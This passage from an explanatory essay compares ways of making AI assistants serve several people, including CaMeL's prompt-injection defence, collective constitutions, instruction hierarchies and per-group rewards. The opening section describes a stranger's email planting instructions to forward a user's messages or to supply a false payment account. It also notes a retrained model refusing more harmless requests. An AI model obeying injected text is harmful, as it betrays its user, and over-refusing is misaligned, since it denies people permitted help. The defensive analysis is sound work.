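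Simple identity checks don't stop a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. An assistant that works for Ana has her permissions, and a stranger can send her an email containing instructions for the assistant. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called CaMeL, which separates the user's instructions from the data the assistant reads while carrying them out.

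Suppose Ana asks an assistant to pay the invoice that Ben has emailed.

1. A planning model reads Ana's request, but not the email, and writes a short program with the necessary steps.
2. A second model reads the email and picks out the amount and the account number. It has no access to tools, so it can't send messages or make payments.
3. A separate piece of software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
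4. Before each action, it checks those records against a security policy.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all of Ana's messages, they aren't forwarded, because the program has no such step. The email could still contain a false account number, so the policy can require Ana to confirm any payment to an account that came from an email. CaMeL's records are a form of capability, and capabilities were also Hardy's remedy for the compiler at Tymshare.

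Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place (an early version of the paper reported 67%), compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL has particular trouble when the right steps depend on what the assistant reads. If Ana says "do whatever Ben's email asks", the planning model can't write a useful program because it has no access to the email.

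CaMeL uses ordinary language models without retraining them, so developers can keep their existing alignment methods. It also assumes one principal, since it treats everything in the user's request as trusted. Developers could extend its records to several users. If Ana may see a salary and Ben may not, the software could block the model from sending Ben the figure. But if the policy lets both of them change the travel budget, the software will approve both Ana's $700 and Ben's $400. Someone also has to write the policies, and if those policies require confirmation too often, people may start to approve everything without looking.

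### A merged target

Developers can also settle disagreements before training, by collecting many people's views and combining them into one set of principles. They then train a model on those principles as if one person had written them. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues did this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

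About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Software grouped the participants by opinion, and the researchers favoured rules with support in every group. They turned these into a constitution and used it to train a model by a standard method, in which a language model judges answers against the constitution's principles. For comparison, they trained a second model on principles that Anthropic had written.

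The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So at least in this case, the public's principles didn't make the model less useful.

This option keeps nearly all of the single-principal method. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the researchers chose the aggregation rule openly, and people could object to it before training began. But the rule produced agreement partly by leaving out what people disagreed about. The groups were divided over one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither got into the constitution. When the answer to a user's question depends on how that conflict is resolved, the model still has to answer, using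 whatever it learned elsewhere.

OpenAI has consulted the public on a similar scale. According to *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies for the early 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. Later that year, OpenAI compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed with it. It adopted some of their suggested changes and rejected or postponed others. Its list of changes for September 2025 includes several improvements based on public input. OpenAI still decided which suggestions to accept, so the public mostly informed one principal's decision rather than sharing in it.

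A merged target can leave some choices to each user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of rules that users can't change and a larger set of defaults that they can. For instance, a user's request to be mocked normally overrides a default against abuse. Ana can therefore have blunt answers and Ben polite ones, without anyone choosing one style for the whole population. This works for private conversations but not for the travel budget, because Ana and Ben can't each have their own version of it.

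### Separate roles and rewards in training

The most thorough option is to train on data that shows different people want different things. Some of this work extends rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training a model with five levels of authority, because published methods had covered only three or four. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a reward model. The new version also accounts for how serious each mistake is, so letting a web page override a safety rule counts as a worse error than breaking a rule near the bottom of the ranking. A model trained this way should follow the ranking more reliably, but it still needs the ranking to determine whose instructions prevail.

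Using separate rewards changes more of the training method. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues grouped labellers by their choices and fitted a reward model for each group. They then trained the language model to maximize the lowest group's reward. Compared with single-reward RLHF, this raised the rate at which the minority group preferred the model's answers by more than 33%, without making the majority worse off.

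Ana might still object to this rule. Protecting the worst-off group seems fair when one group gains a little from an answer and another loses a lot, but it could also let a small group that dislikes almost every answer control the result. The method also has to compare the groups' rewards to find the lowest one, and Arrow doubted that such comparisons made sense. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise combines everyone's weights into a single result.

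Old comparison data may not contain the disagreements that these methods need. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. When labellers choose between two answers with nearly the same tone and values, they can't show that they want different things. The researchers also found that generating deliberately varied answers made it much easier for training methods to learn people's different preferences, and they collected nearly 200,000 comparisons this way.

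Separate user roles have less evidence behind them, because Yang and colleagues proposed the format without training a model to use it. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers fix a model's role labels during training, so an application can't simply add a new one later. The loyalty reward that Huang, Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 worked without a new format, but it taught the agent to serve only one person.

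### Which of these are redesigns?

Under the definitions used for operating systems and databases, only part of the last option is clearly a redesign of an alignment method.

| Option | What developers keep | What they add or replace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy per principal | The model, its training and the agent software | A separate container for each principal | Layer |
| Ranked principals | The chat format and the training method | New training examples, or ranks in the prompt | Patch |
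| Permission checks outside the model | The model and its training | A program that controls the model's actions | Layer for the model, redesign for the agent |
| A merged target | The training method | A consultation before training | Layer |
| Separate user roles | Old conversations, as the case of one user | Role labels and new conversations | Patch to the format, with retraining |
| Separate rewards | The language model and much of its training | The reward model, the objective and often the data | Redesign |

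The language models inside CaMeL work as before, but a fixed program replaces the ordinary agent's arrangement, in which one model reads everything and chooses each step as it goes. Users lose some tasks that the ordinary agent could do.

Separate rewards for each person count as a redesign because a single reward model can't supply them. Its data often doesn't record who made each comparison, and its objective doesn't include a second person's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a range of scores, which can show that people disagree but not who wants what.

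Developers can combine the options. A company might run a separate copy of the assistant for each team, rank the instructions within each team, and put permission checks around the tools. That would solve most isolation problems and many authority problems. When two people have equal authority over the same thing, the company would still have to choose an aggregation rule, such as a vote, taking turns or a decision by their manager. An assistant trained for one principal could then carry out the result.

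### Is retraining cheaper than rewriting an operating system?

Retraining a model is usually easier than rebuilding an operating system, at least when developers can start from a finished model. Multics, an operating system for many users, took five years and about 150 person-years of work to open at MIT. OpenAI's researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by fine-tuning it, or training the existing model further, and they used other models to write many of the examples. Developers also retrain their models regularly for other reasons. OpenAI's release notes list new or updated models in March, May and July 2026. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring had detected a rise in problematic content.

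Engineers kept old operating systems inside layers largely because people depended on programs that would have taken years to rewrite. Developers of language models have less reason to preserve an old training method, because most instructions to a model are in ordinary language, and a new model can usually follow them, even if it responds somewhat differently. This difference weakens the comparison with early computing. A redesigned reward might reach users in the next release, so "rebuilding" is a poor description of the change if it suggests years of delay and the loss of old software.

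But retraining gives less assurance than new hardware or a new supervisor. Once engineers had added base-and-bound registers, the processor checked every address a program used. A trained model follows a rule only with some probability, and the drop in performance from tests with two levels to tests with many suggests that success on one version of the rule may not carry over to another. Retraining can also make something else worse. The model in *The Instruction Hierarchy* refused more harmless requests, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 in the multi-user tests of Yang and colleagues. Developers who need a firm guarantee that Ben can't read Ana's files still have to build identities, permissions and isolation outside the model, and that work is much closer to operating-system engineering in both kind and effort.

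Fine-tuning is also only part of the work. Lily Zhang, Milli and colleagues needed data from thousands of people in several countries to show how those people differed. Chakraborty and colleagues could have switched from protecting the worst-off group to using an average by changing a small part of the training code. But persuading Ana and Ben to accept either rule is a separate job, which cheaper training doesn't shorten.
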